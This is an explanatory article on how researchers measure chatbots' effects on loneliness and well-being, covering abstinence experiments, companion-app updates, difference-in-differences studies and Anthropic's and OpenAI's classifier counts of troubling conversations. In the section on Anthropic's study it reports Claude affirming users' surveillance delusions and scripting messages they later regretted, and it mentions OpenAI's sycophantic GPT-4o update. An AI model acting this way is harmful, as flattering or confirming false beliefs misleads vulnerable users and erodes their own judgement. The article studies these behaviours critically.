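| Frequency of contact in person | +0.18 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14, not significant |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05, not significant |
| Emotional state and wider well-being | no significant difference |
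| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 (p = 0.016) |

In daily reports, the two-week group also met more people. Zhao and colleagues state in the abstract that stopping significantly increased the time people spent socialising, but the average difference was not significant (p = 0.077). The difference did grow significantly over the two weeks. Working time hardly changed, but the researchers measured hours, not output, so people may have got less done in the same time.

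When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the answers described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% a worse or mixed social life. In nearly 8% of the answers, people said they had turned to others for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. This suggests how using a chatbot for work could make someone lonelier. A person who asks ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet instead of asking a colleague misses a conversation with that colleague.

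### How firm the result is

The effect is small and uncertain. A p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than that, but it still had to reach about 0.09 SD to be significant. If the true effect is 0.05 SD, any significant estimate would have exaggerated it. The researchers also preregistered loneliness and emotional state as separate hypotheses and did not correct for testing both. A simple correction would require a p-value below 0.025.

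The null results are also inconclusive. At the follow-up, the two-week group's emotional state was a non-significant 0.08 SD better, but the data are compatible with an improvement of about 0.2 SD.

Participants also knew how long they had stopped using AI, so those who stopped for two weeks could guess what the researchers hoped to find. The one-day comparison reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. One result suggests that guessing may have affected their answers. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the comparison group (0.43 SD), but the groups did not differ significantly among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage records. Both findings could be true, because the records are noisy and leave out other assistants. But if people overstated how much they had cut down, they may also have overstated how much less lonely they felt.

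About 86% of the two-week group completed the experiment's final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, probably because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. Even if stopping had no effect, this difference could make the one-day group look lonelier if people whose social lives were improving tended to lose interest in surveys, because more of them would be missing from that group. To create a gap of 0.10 SD in the final survey, the people who left would need to have improved by about 0.54 SD more than the average for their group. That is a large difference, so dropout of this kind probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but it could explain part of it.

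Only 442 people answered the follow-up survey, 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group. There is no good evidence that the benefit grew after people went back to AI, because the follow-up estimate, though larger, has a confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.30 SD, which includes the earlier estimate. The benefit may have lasted because people kept up the contacts they had made.

About 19% of those in the two-week group who finished the experiment had used AI when they weren't supposed to. The analysis rightly keeps them in their randomly assigned group, but their AI use would make the effect of stopping look smaller. If these participants gained nothing, the effect on people who did stop would be nearer 0.12 SD.

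The experiment cannot show how giving up AI would affect people who refuse to do so. Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users the researchers screened, 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The others may have needed it for their jobs, been attached to it, or thought $40 was too little.

The people who used AI most each day did not gain the most from stopping, although we might expect them to if AI use causes loneliness. People with older ChatGPT accounts did gain more, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines. Neither result is strong evidence, because daily use was self-reported and early adopters differ from later ones in many ways.

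Zhao and colleagues also tested whether extra socialising explained the fall in loneliness. People's social lives one week into the experiment statistically accounted for some of the effect at the end, and their satisfaction with those social lives accounted for more of it than the time they spent socialising. This mediation analysis was exploratory, and it has the same weakness as the one in Ibrahim's trial of sycophantic chatbots, because people were not randomly assigned to socialise more. Researchers could test the explanation properly by asking a random half of the people who stop using AI to take their questions to friends and colleagues, and the other half to use a search engine.

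An OpenAI research grant funded the participants' compensation, but OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis. A sponsor would be unlikely to want this result.

### Stopping is not starting in reverse

It is tempting to conclude that if giving up AI makes people 0.10 SD less lonely, taking it up must have made them 0.10 SD lonelier. But these are different comparisons:

effect of starting = life after adopting AI − life if one had never adopted it

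effect of stopping = life after giving AI up − life if one had carried on

The effect of stopping ChatGPT use could be smaller than the effect of starting it. For example, a student who adopted ChatGPT in 2023 may have quit her study group, which then disbanded. Giving up ChatGPT for two weeks doesn't bring the group back, so the experiment wouldn't detect that loss.

The two-week effect could also be larger than the long-run effect. Someone who has arranged his job around AI suddenly needs a lot of help without it, and asks for help far more often than he did before ChatGPT existed. After six months he might have learned to manage alone. He also knows he will get ChatGPT back after two weeks, so he can put off the dullest tasks until then and spend the evening with friends. The daily gap in socialising was still widening when the experiment ended, so nobody knows where it would have settled.

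One person giving up AI also differs from everyone giving it up. When a single employee stops using it, her colleagues still have it, and it may save them enough time to answer her questions. If the whole office stopped, they would be busier and might be less willing to help. But they would have questions of their own, so everybody would have more conversations. The experiment also leaves out effects on the people participants turned to, such as a mother's pleasure when her son rings to ask for a recipe.

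### The Facebook study that set the pattern

Zhao and colleagues' experiment resembles one that the economists Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran before the 2018 US midterm elections. They paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). According to Stanford Magazine's *ALL RIGHT NOW*, they recruited people who spent at least 15 minutes a day on Facebook, the same minimum that Zhao and colleagues later set for ChatGPT.

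Stanford's page on *The welfare effects of social media* explains that the economists measured how much money 2,844 users would want in exchange for deactivating Facebook for four weeks, then randomly assigned some of them to do so and verified that they had. Asking for a price, rather than offering everyone a flat $40, shows how the people willing to stop differ from those who would want much more, and lets researchers see whether the price changes. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* reports that the amount people would accept to deactivate fell by 14% after the four weeks. Users may have found that they missed Facebook less than they expected, or they may have lost the habit.

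Allcott and colleagues found that people who gave up Facebook spent more time with family and friends, as people who gave up AI did, but also more time watching television alone. Giving up Facebook improved well-being, whereas giving up AI had no significant effect on any measure of well-being other than loneliness. The Facebook experiment lasted twice as long, which could explain the difference, but people also use Facebook and ChatGPT for different things.

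In the Facebook study, people who left also knew less about the news, although they became less politically polarised. People who give up AI probably lose something too, such as a quick answer about a rash or a second opinion on a contract. A full account of whether AI is good for its users would have to weigh these losses against the gain in human company.

### When a product changes overnight

Some people have lost a chatbot without agreeing to it. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Boles explains that the change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy. For those subscribers, the update was a natural experiment, because the Italian regulator had no reason to base its actions on their moods.

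Julian De Freitas of Harvard and his colleagues studied how people respond when a chatbot's personality changes, using the Replika update and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Of the posts that expressed an attachment-related loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

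These figures describe posts, and different people may have been posting after the update. Suppose a forum has 100 posts a month, 13 of them negative. After an update, 40 upset users who have never posted before write one post each. Now 53 of the 140 posts are negative, or 38%, even though none of the regulars feels any worse. The newcomers' distress is real, but the rise from 13% to 38% doesn't show how common such distress is among Replika's users. Researchers could follow the same posters through the update, although this would still leave out people who never post.

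The Replika forum changed more than the ChatGPT forum, which De Freitas's team found consistent with Replika's focus on intimate relationships. The difference could also be due to OpenAI announcing GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's change was abrupt. Two events are too few to separate these explanations. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that users' reactions to losing a companion depend on whom they hold responsible, how final they think the loss is and how human the companion seems. If so, the harm from an update depends partly on how the company carries it out.

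GPT-4o's withdrawal was messier than Replika's update. OpenAI first cut off most users' access, then brought the model back as an option after protests (The Decoder, *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*). It retired the model for good in February 2026. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest. Many people were grieving, but others were angry because OpenAI had taken away their choice of model, or because they had spent months learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around them. An angry post is therefore not by itself a sign of emotional dependence.

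It is also unclear what users lost. Protesters called the newer models cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), an assessment of successive GPT models, disputes this explanation. A natural experiment can show the effect of replacing one model with another, but not which of the many differences between them caused it.

### Adding a comparison group

Researchers can remove changes that would have happened anyway by adding a comparison group, a method called difference-in-differences:

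effect = change among people affected − change among people not affected

Suppose researchers had surveyed users of Replika and of a similar app in January and March 2023, scoring their loneliness from 0 to 100. These numbers are invented:

| | January | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika users | 50 | 56 | +6 |
| Users of the other app | 44 | 46 | +2 |
| Estimated effect of the update | | | +4 |

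The method compares changes in loneliness rather than levels, so it doesn't matter that Replika's users were lonelier from the start. It requires the parallel trends assumption, which is that without the update, their loneliness would have risen by the same two points as everyone else's.

This assumption can easily fail. Valentine's Day fell between the two surveys. If more of Replika's users were single, the day may have raised their loneliness by four points and the other group's by two, and that two-point difference would account for half of the estimated effect. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel during earlier months. If they did, that is reassuring, but the groups might still have diverged later even without the change. The comparison group must also be unaffected by the event. If unhappy Replika users moved to the other app, its average loneliness would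 rise and the method would understate the harm.

### Replika users on Reddit

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Aalto University in Finland, applied this method to Reddit posts by people starting to use Replika. It followed 1,984 users for a year before and a year after their first post in a Replika forum, though they may have started using Replika before that post. It compared them with three groups: people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither.

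Replika users differ from other people on Reddit, so the researchers estimated each person's probability of being a Replika user from how often they posted, the words they used and how often they sounded lonely, depressed or suicidal. They then compared people with similar probabilities. Classifiers estimated the share of each person's posts that expressed loneliness or suicidal thoughts.

Yuan and colleagues found that after people began posting about Replika, they expressed more loneliness and suicidal thoughts relative to every comparison group. For loneliness, the gap was 63% to 106%, depending on the group. These percentages are large partly because such posts are rare. In the difference-in-differences analysis, expressed loneliness rose by only about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points.

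Less than half of the gap in loneliness came from Replika users getting lonelier. The paper labels the figures below only as mean differences, but they fit its other results if read as the proportional change in each group.

| Group | Change in lonely posts | Change in suicidal posts |
|---|---|---|
| Replika users | +3% | +12% |
| Users of ChatGPT and similar chatbots | −43% | −19% |
| Voice assistant users | −47% | −10% |
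| Neither | −30% | −17% |

Replika users sounded about as lonely as before, while the comparison groups sounded much less lonely. If the comparison groups show what would have happened without Replika, the app prevented a recovery, but matching may have created that recovery. To resemble Replika users, the comparison groups had to include people who sounded lonely in the first year. Some of those people were having a bad year and could be expected to feel better the next year. If Replika users' loneliness is more often long-lasting, it would persist with or without the app. Yuan and colleagues report that the groups followed parallel trends beforehand, but this check can miss the problem because they chose the comparison groups for their resemblance to Replika users during that same year.

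The starting date is also doubtful, because a person's first post about Replika may come long after they first use it. Some people may have joined the forum because of the February 2023 update, and the study would count their grief at losing a companion as an effect of starting to use Replika. People who join a Replika forum also have a new reason to write about companionship and loss, and a classifier that relies on words could misclassify those posts as signs of loneliness.

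Other results depended on the comparison group. Replika users' posts expressed 20% less anxiety than voice assistant users' posts, but the difference from each of the other two groups was not significant. The researchers also interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots. Many valued having somewhere to talk without being judged, while some described over-reliance and withdrawal from other people. The evidence from Reddit leaves the effect on users unclear, and Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us".

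Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people to use an AI companion for three weeks, so Yuan and colleagues are too pessimistic in arguing that doing so would be neither practical nor ethical. The argument is stronger against assigning people to use one for a year.

### Learning from staged releases

The best model for studying a whole community is Facebook's arrival at American colleges. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges at different times before opening to the general public in September 2006 (Medical Xpress, 2022). In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the arrival dates with data on students' mental health. They found that Facebook's arrival at a college worsened mental health there and made students more likely to report that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. The likely cause, according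 to Medical Xpress, is unfavourable comparisons with other students.

A staged release lets colleges that are still waiting serve as the comparison group. In this invented example, College A gets Facebook in 2004 and College B in early 2006:

| Students in poor mental health | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| College A | 20% | 25% | 28% |
| College B | 16% | 18% | 23% |

Between 2003 and 2005, the share rises by five percentage points at A and two at B, so the estimated effect of Facebook is three points. Between 2005 and 2007, the share rises by five points at B and three at A, so the estimate is only two. The second estimate is too low if Facebook is still making things worse at A, because A's rise includes some of that harm. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each college only with those that don't yet have Facebook, although they learn nothing from the period after the last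 college joins.

The study counts every student at a college, so it includes effects on those who stayed off Facebook while their friends made plans there. The experiments that paid individuals to stop using Facebook could not measure these effects. The study still assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have followed parallel trends across colleges. Facebook started at Harvard, and if mental health at the most selective colleges was already declining faster than elsewhere, some of the apparent harm would have happened anyway. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the early site had no feed of content and no general photo sharing, so the result may not apply to social media today.

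An AI company could improve on this by randomising the order of release. OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update within two days. It could instead have released the update to a randomly chosen half of university towns three months before the others. Apart from any effect of the update, trends in the two groups of towns would then differ only by chance.

Such a study would need many towns, because people in the same town share a job market, the weather and much else. Suppose that 1% of the variation in loneliness is between towns and the rest is between people within them. If researchers survey m people in each town, the number of people they need is multiplied by

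1 + (m − 1) × 0.01

With 100 people per town, this roughly doubles the sample needed to detect a shift of 0.1 SD, from 1,570 to about 3,120 people per group, or 32 towns per group. Surveying more people in each town reduces the number of towns needed, but never below about 16 per group. A company with users in thousands of towns could easily include that many. But it could hold back only its own product, so people in the waiting towns could still use a competitor's.

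Braghieri, Levy and Makarin learned how students felt from a national survey of college students' health that had been running for years, so they did not need Facebook to collect that data. Outside researchers could study chatbots in the same way if companies published when and where they released each major change, and if health surveys recorded where people lived and when they answered.

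## What Anthropic and OpenAI counted in their chat logs

AI companies have their users' conversations, which outside researchers lack. In late 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI each used automated classifiers to count troubling conversations among their users. Both companies found that such conversations are a tiny share of the total but still numerous, because so many people use chatbots. The counts don't show that a chatbot made anyone worse off. They are also uncertain, because when troubling conversations are this rare, even a classifier that makes very few mistakes can flag more harmless conversations than troubling ones.

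### What Anthropic was looking for

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for disempowerment in 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, a chatbot could convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into caring less about it, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

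Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to live by their values. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS is not disempowered. Deferring to an expert does not count by itself either.

This definition is hard to apply to a transcript because people rarely state their values to a chatbot. The researchers therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment. They compare this to a visit to a doctor, who could disempower a patient because she controls his prescriptions and explains his illness to him. Whether she does depends on whether she acts in what he considers his best interest.

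| Kind of potential | What happens in the conversation | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude supports doubtful beliefs or sounds surer than it should | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user |
| Value judgement distortion | The user asks Claude to decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude |
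| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that involve personal values | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

A conversation counted as actual disempowerment only if it contained evidence that the potential had been realised, such as the user saying that they had acted on a false belief or that they regretted sending a message Claude had written.

The bar for disempowerment potential is much lower than the bar for harm. In a separate test with invented conversations, a tired user who hasn't eaten by 1 pm asks the AI to decide what he should do next. The researchers' grading model judged that a reply ordering him to eat supported disempowerment, though many hungry people would prefer a direct order. It passed a reply that also told him to eat but asked what seemed doable.

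### How the analysis worked

Language models did nearly all the reading, in four steps:

1. **Screening.** Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, discarded conversations that had no bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical ones, and conversations in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.
2. **Severity rating.** Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. It also rated four "amplifying factors": whether the user treated Claude as an authority, was attached to it, relied on it to function, or was vulnerable. If any potential was moderate or severe, Opus checked for signs of actual disempowerment.
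3. **Summarising.** Opus wrote a short description of what the user and Claude had done.
4. **Clustering.** Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group.

The researchers read the group summaries instead of the conversations, using methods from Clio, an Anthropic tool for studying conversations without people reading them (Tamkin, McCain et al., *Clio*). To protect privacy, Clio prompts the models that describe each conversation and summarise each group to leave out private information. It also discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model checks the group summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

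Tamkin and colleagues audited Clio's output for 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. They can't guarantee privacy mathematically, because that is difficult for free text. They also tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. This result is good evidence that Clio can distinguish topics such as cooking and coding, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can detect when Claude has encouraged a delusion.

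Discarding small groups makes rare harms harder to study. If four users came to harm in the same unusual way, their conversations could still count towards the overall rates, but the researchers might never see a summary of what happened.

### What Anthropic found

The table shows the main rates, with the approximate number of conversations in the sample.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Number |
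|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% | 270 |
| Severe user vulnerability | about 1 in 300 | 5,000 |

Conversations with severe potential for value judgement distortion or action distortion were rarer than those with severe potential for reality distortion, but each type occurred more than once per 10,000 conversations. Opus found no signs of actual value judgement distortion.

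Opus also looked for actual distortion in conversations with moderate potential, which are far more common than severe ones, so many of the 720 may have come from that group. Dividing 0.048% by 0.076% therefore doesn't show that most of the severe conversations did damage.

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A company that tracked only the overall average could therefore miss a large change in conversations about relationships.

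In conversations with reality distortion potential, Claude more often affirmed what users already believed than invented something false. Some users thought they were under surveillance, and Claude told them that coincidences and technical glitches proved it. Others asked Claude what to text a partner, sent the reply word for word and came back for the next one. In one group of about 50 conversations with signs of actual action distortion, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users generally asked for these judgments and scripts and seldom objected to them.

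Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe reality distortion potential. The estimate assumes that the chatbot's users and replies resemble Claude's, which the researchers doubt because models behave differently and attract different people.

### How accurate the ratings were

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales, for 350 ratings in all. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. This is fairly good agreement for a subjective task, but it doesn't establish how many of the 1,140 conversations rated severe were really severe.

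One problem is that a match "within one level" counts a moderate conversation rated severe as a success. The researchers' summaries of reality distortion covered about 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, and moderate ones outnumbered severe ones by roughly five to one. Suppose 6,000 conversations were really moderate and Opus rated a tenth of them severe. Those 600 mistakes would make up more than half of the severe count. If Opus rated severe conversations moderate at the same rate, it would make far fewer of those mistakes, because there are fewer severe conversations.

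Harmless conversations wrongly rated as severe can have a similar effect. Opus read 110,233 conversations. If it wrongly rated 1% of them as severe, that would produce about 1,100 false alarms, almost the entire published figure. A check on 50 conversations can't rule this out, because even if Opus had made no false alarms in 50 harmless conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%.

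The researchers tested the screening step by having Opus rate 5,000 other conversations, including those that Haiku would have discarded. Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations in which Opus found a moderate or severe potential or amplifying factor. This test can't reveal conversations that both models misjudged.

The classifiers for actual disempowerment had the weakest check. The researchers adjusted the instructions until the output agreed with their judgement on a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations. That rules out a high rate of false alarms, but when a classifier flags only 0.048% of conversations, even a very low false-alarm rate could account for most of the flagged ones.

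### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that 0.076% of conversations really are severe, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million conversations, it would produce these results:

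| | Really severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 684 | 999 | 1,683 |
| Not flagged | 76 | 998,241 | 998,317 |
| Total | 760 | 999,240 | 1,000,000 |

Only 684 of the 1,683 flagged conversations, or about 41%, are real cases. Reporting the raw count would overstate the problem by a factor of 2.2. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand, but there are more than 1,300 harmless conversations for every severe one.

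These error rates are invented, and Anthropic's must be somewhat different. Opus flagged 0.076% of conversations as severe, so false alarms can't have exceeded that share, and the specificity of the whole process must have been at least 99.92%. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty about the true rate. It would be about 0.03% with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.95%, and about 0.08% with the same sensitivity and no false alarms.

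A classifier can look much better in a test than in use if severe conversations are more common in the test. In a test set where 5% of conversations are severe, the classifier in the example would be right about 98% of the conversations it flags. Sharma and colleagues deliberately included extra severe conversations in their test, which is sensible when they are so rare. But this means the test results don't directly give the share of flagged conversations in ordinary traffic that are real.

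### Correcting the count

An audit can correct the raw count. People read a random sample of the flagged conversations and a random sample of the others, without knowing which are which, and decide which cases are real. The corrected count is

real cases = (flagged × share of flagged that are real) + (not flagged × share of those that are real)

In the example, this gives 1,683 × 0.406 + 998,317 × 0.000076, or 684 + 76 = 760, which is the true number.

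If auditors read 400 of the 1,683 flagged conversations and find 163 real cases, they can estimate that the classifier caught between about 610 and 760 in all. Estimating how many it missed is much harder, because only about one in 13,000 unflagged conversations is a real case. Auditors who read 10,000 unflagged conversations would probably find one real case or none.

Auditors can save effort by concentrating on the conversations most likely to contain missed cases. Suppose the classifier rated 6,000 conversations moderate, and 60 of the 76 missed cases are among them. Auditors who read a random 1,000 of these would find about ten missed cases, and multiplying by six gives an estimate of about 60. They would still need to read some of the conversations rated harmless, in case the classifier misses a whole type of problem.

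Anthropic's audit relied on one person's judgement to label the test set, so nobody can tell how often a second person would have disagreed.

Auditing also requires people to read private conversations, which Clio was built to avoid. Sharma and colleagues drew their test set from conversations that users had sent to Anthropic by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This respects privacy, but people who send feedback may not be typical users. A company could instead ask a random sample of users for permission to read some of their conversations, though those with the most to hide would probably refuse most often. Some users also donate conversations to outside researchers, but they may not be typical either.

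### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers tracked trends in rated conversations, which it keeps longer. They sampled 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, particularly after May 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The timing of the rise roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rise continued gradually for months, whereas a change in the model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Everyone moved to newer models over the same period, so there was no comparison group.

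Risky subjects such as mental health and relationships also became more common in the sample, while software development became less common. This shift can't explain the whole rise, because the rates increased within the risky subjects too. People may have brought more serious problems to Claude as they came to trust it, or they may have become more willing to say how bad they felt.

The people who rate conversations may also have changed. As Claude got better at coding, for example, fewer programmers may have pressed thumbs-down to complain about bugs, leaving emotional conversations as a larger share of the ratings. The published figures suggest that a drop in complaints would explain only a small rise in the share of troubling conversations. Thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% to 83.6% of the total over the period. If this happened only because complaints disappeared, the total number of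 ratings would have fallen by about 9%, and an unchanged number of troubling conversations would have risen from, say, 4% of the total to 4.4%. Other changes in who gives ratings could have had larger effects.

Classifier errors can also distort trends. In the worked example, if severe conversations doubled from 760 to 1,520 per million, flagged conversations would rise by only 41%, from 1,683 to 2,366 per million, because the number of false alarms would stay about the same. False alarms could also make a rise appear where there was none, for instance if newer models wrote in a more emphatic style that the classifier mistook for encouragement.

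### What the high ratings mean

Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received more approval than the average of about 80%. This is a worry for any company that trains models on users' ratings, as OpenAI did before its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Conversations with signs of actual reality distortion also had above-average ratings, which suggests that people who had adopted a false belief usually didn't realise it. Ratings were well below average when there were signs of actual action distortion, which is unsurprising because the classifier counted regret as one of those signs.

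The ratings don't show that users liked these conversations because of the disempowerment. A user who asks whether her boyfriend loves her may be grateful for any attentive answer, and might have given a more careful one the same thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues had no ratings of alternative replies for comparison.

They also found that risky subjects tended to be more popular in months when conversations about them had more disempowerment potential. For mental health, the correlation was 0.92. But popularity and disempowerment potential both rose during the year, and any two quantities that rise over the same 14 months will be strongly correlated, whether or not one affects the other.

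### OpenAI's weekly estimates

Anthropic's study focused on how conversations could affect users, whereas OpenAI counted users who seemed to be in trouble. The table shows OpenAI's estimates from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025).

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
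| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, which also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Adding them would overstate the total because some people showed more than one sign.

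OpenAI published less about the accuracy of its counts than Anthropic did. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and experts comparing model responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. But that rate measures agreement on whether ChatGPT had responded well, not whether a user was suicidal. OpenAI did not report the sensitivity or specificity of the system that detected these users. It said it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough real cases, and warned that the estimates might change materially.

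If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one weekly user in a thousand as suicidal, false alarms would account for 800,000 people, or two-thirds of the total. Missed cases would make the total too low, since many people hide suicidal plans or hint at them in words that a classifier doesn't recognise.

OpenAI also reported how well its models responded. An updated version of GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The test was deliberately difficult, so this result doesn't mean that 9% of the 1.2 million people received a bad response. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its models were handling badly, and the error rates don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI estimated that undesired responses to sensitive conversations had fallen by 65% to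 80% in actual use, but it didn't say how common they were before or after.

OpenAI's more recent publications also concentrate on responses. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports improvements on difficult test conversations but gives no new estimate of how many users are in trouble. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that newer models followed OpenAI's policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* still used the October 2025 rate, calculating that with 900 million weekly users it implies more than 1.35 million people a week. That calculation assumes the rate has stayed the same, although the models and the users have changed.

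### Users, conversations and messages

OpenAI's 0.15% is about twice Anthropic's 0.076%, but the companies looked for different things and counted in different units, so we can't conclude from these figures that ChatGPT is twice as dangerous as Claude.

Suppose that 100,000 people each have ten conversations with a chatbot in a week, and that 760 of the million conversations are troubling. If each of those comes from a different person, 0.76% of users have had a troubling conversation. If they all come from 76 people who have only troubling conversations, 0.076% of users have. The rate per user differs by a factor of ten even though the rate per conversation is the same. Readers could convert one rate into the other only if the company published how many conversations people have and how concentrated the troubling ones are among users.

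The two cases would also call for different responses. A company could try to identify 76 people in serious trouble and direct them to support. If 760 people had one bad conversation each, it would do better to change how the model responds to everyone.

The length of the period matters in the same way. A weekly rate of 0.15% for signs of suicidal planning would mean that 0.15% of users were affected over a year if they were the same people every week, and nearly 8% if they were different people each week. The actual annual figure is presumably somewhere in between, but it can't be calculated from a weekly estimate.

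Even OpenAI's two figures on suicide are hard to compare. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. A few people who write hundreds of messages during a crisis can also raise the share of messages without changing the share of users.

### What happens outside the chat

People sometimes tell a chatbot more than they tell anyone else, and chat logs record it. NPR describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, best friend and therapist hadn't known how bad things were, but she had written about it to ChatGPT for months. Her family found out only after her death, when her friend looked at her laptop.

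But a company can't tell from its logs whether a user who stops writing has recovered, switched to another chatbot, made a friend or died. People who leave because a chatbot hurt them disappear from later samples, so a product could seem to get safer because the people it harmed had left. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. They therefore think their rates of actual disempowerment are probably too low. False alarms could still make those rates too high.

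The Anthropic study also examined each conversation by itself. A woman might ask Claude for advice about her husband in January, about moving out in March and about a lawyer in June. Each conversation could be balanced and sensible even if Claude had gradually talked her out of her marriage. She could equally have decided to leave before January. Linking the conversations would show the order of events, but it would also create a detailed record of her life, which is harder to keep anonymous than a single chat.

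OpenAI explains in its May 2026 post that warning signs may make sense only when combined with an earlier conversation. It now keeps short notes on signs of serious danger for a limited time, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they wouldn't reveal someone slowly losing confidence in her own judgement.

### What would have happened otherwise

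Even a perfect record of users' lives would not show how they would have fared without the chatbot. OpenAI's estimates count people who may be suicidal, and many of them would have been suicidal anyway. OpenAI could have found the same 0.15% whether ChatGPT caused some of these crises, prevented some or had no effect.

Anthropic's study comes closer to measuring the chatbot's own behaviour, because it records whether Claude encouraged a delusion, but it still doesn't show what effect the encouragement had. A man who believes his neighbours are spying on him might have found the same encouragement on an internet forum. Someone who regrets sending a text Claude drafted might have written a crueller one herself.

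Vulnerable users had more conversations with disempowerment potential. Claude may be more harmful to them, but the correlation could also have other causes. People in a crisis are more likely to ask what to do and to describe frightening beliefs. The same model rated both vulnerability and disempowerment potential in each conversation, so a distressing transcript may have raised both ratings. Long conversations also give both more opportunity to appear.

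A recent claim about teenagers has the same problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that teenagers took a break or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. OpenAI presented this as a sign that the reminders work, but many of those conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. To find out how many, OpenAI could show the reminder to a random half of the teenagers due to see one and compare the two halves.

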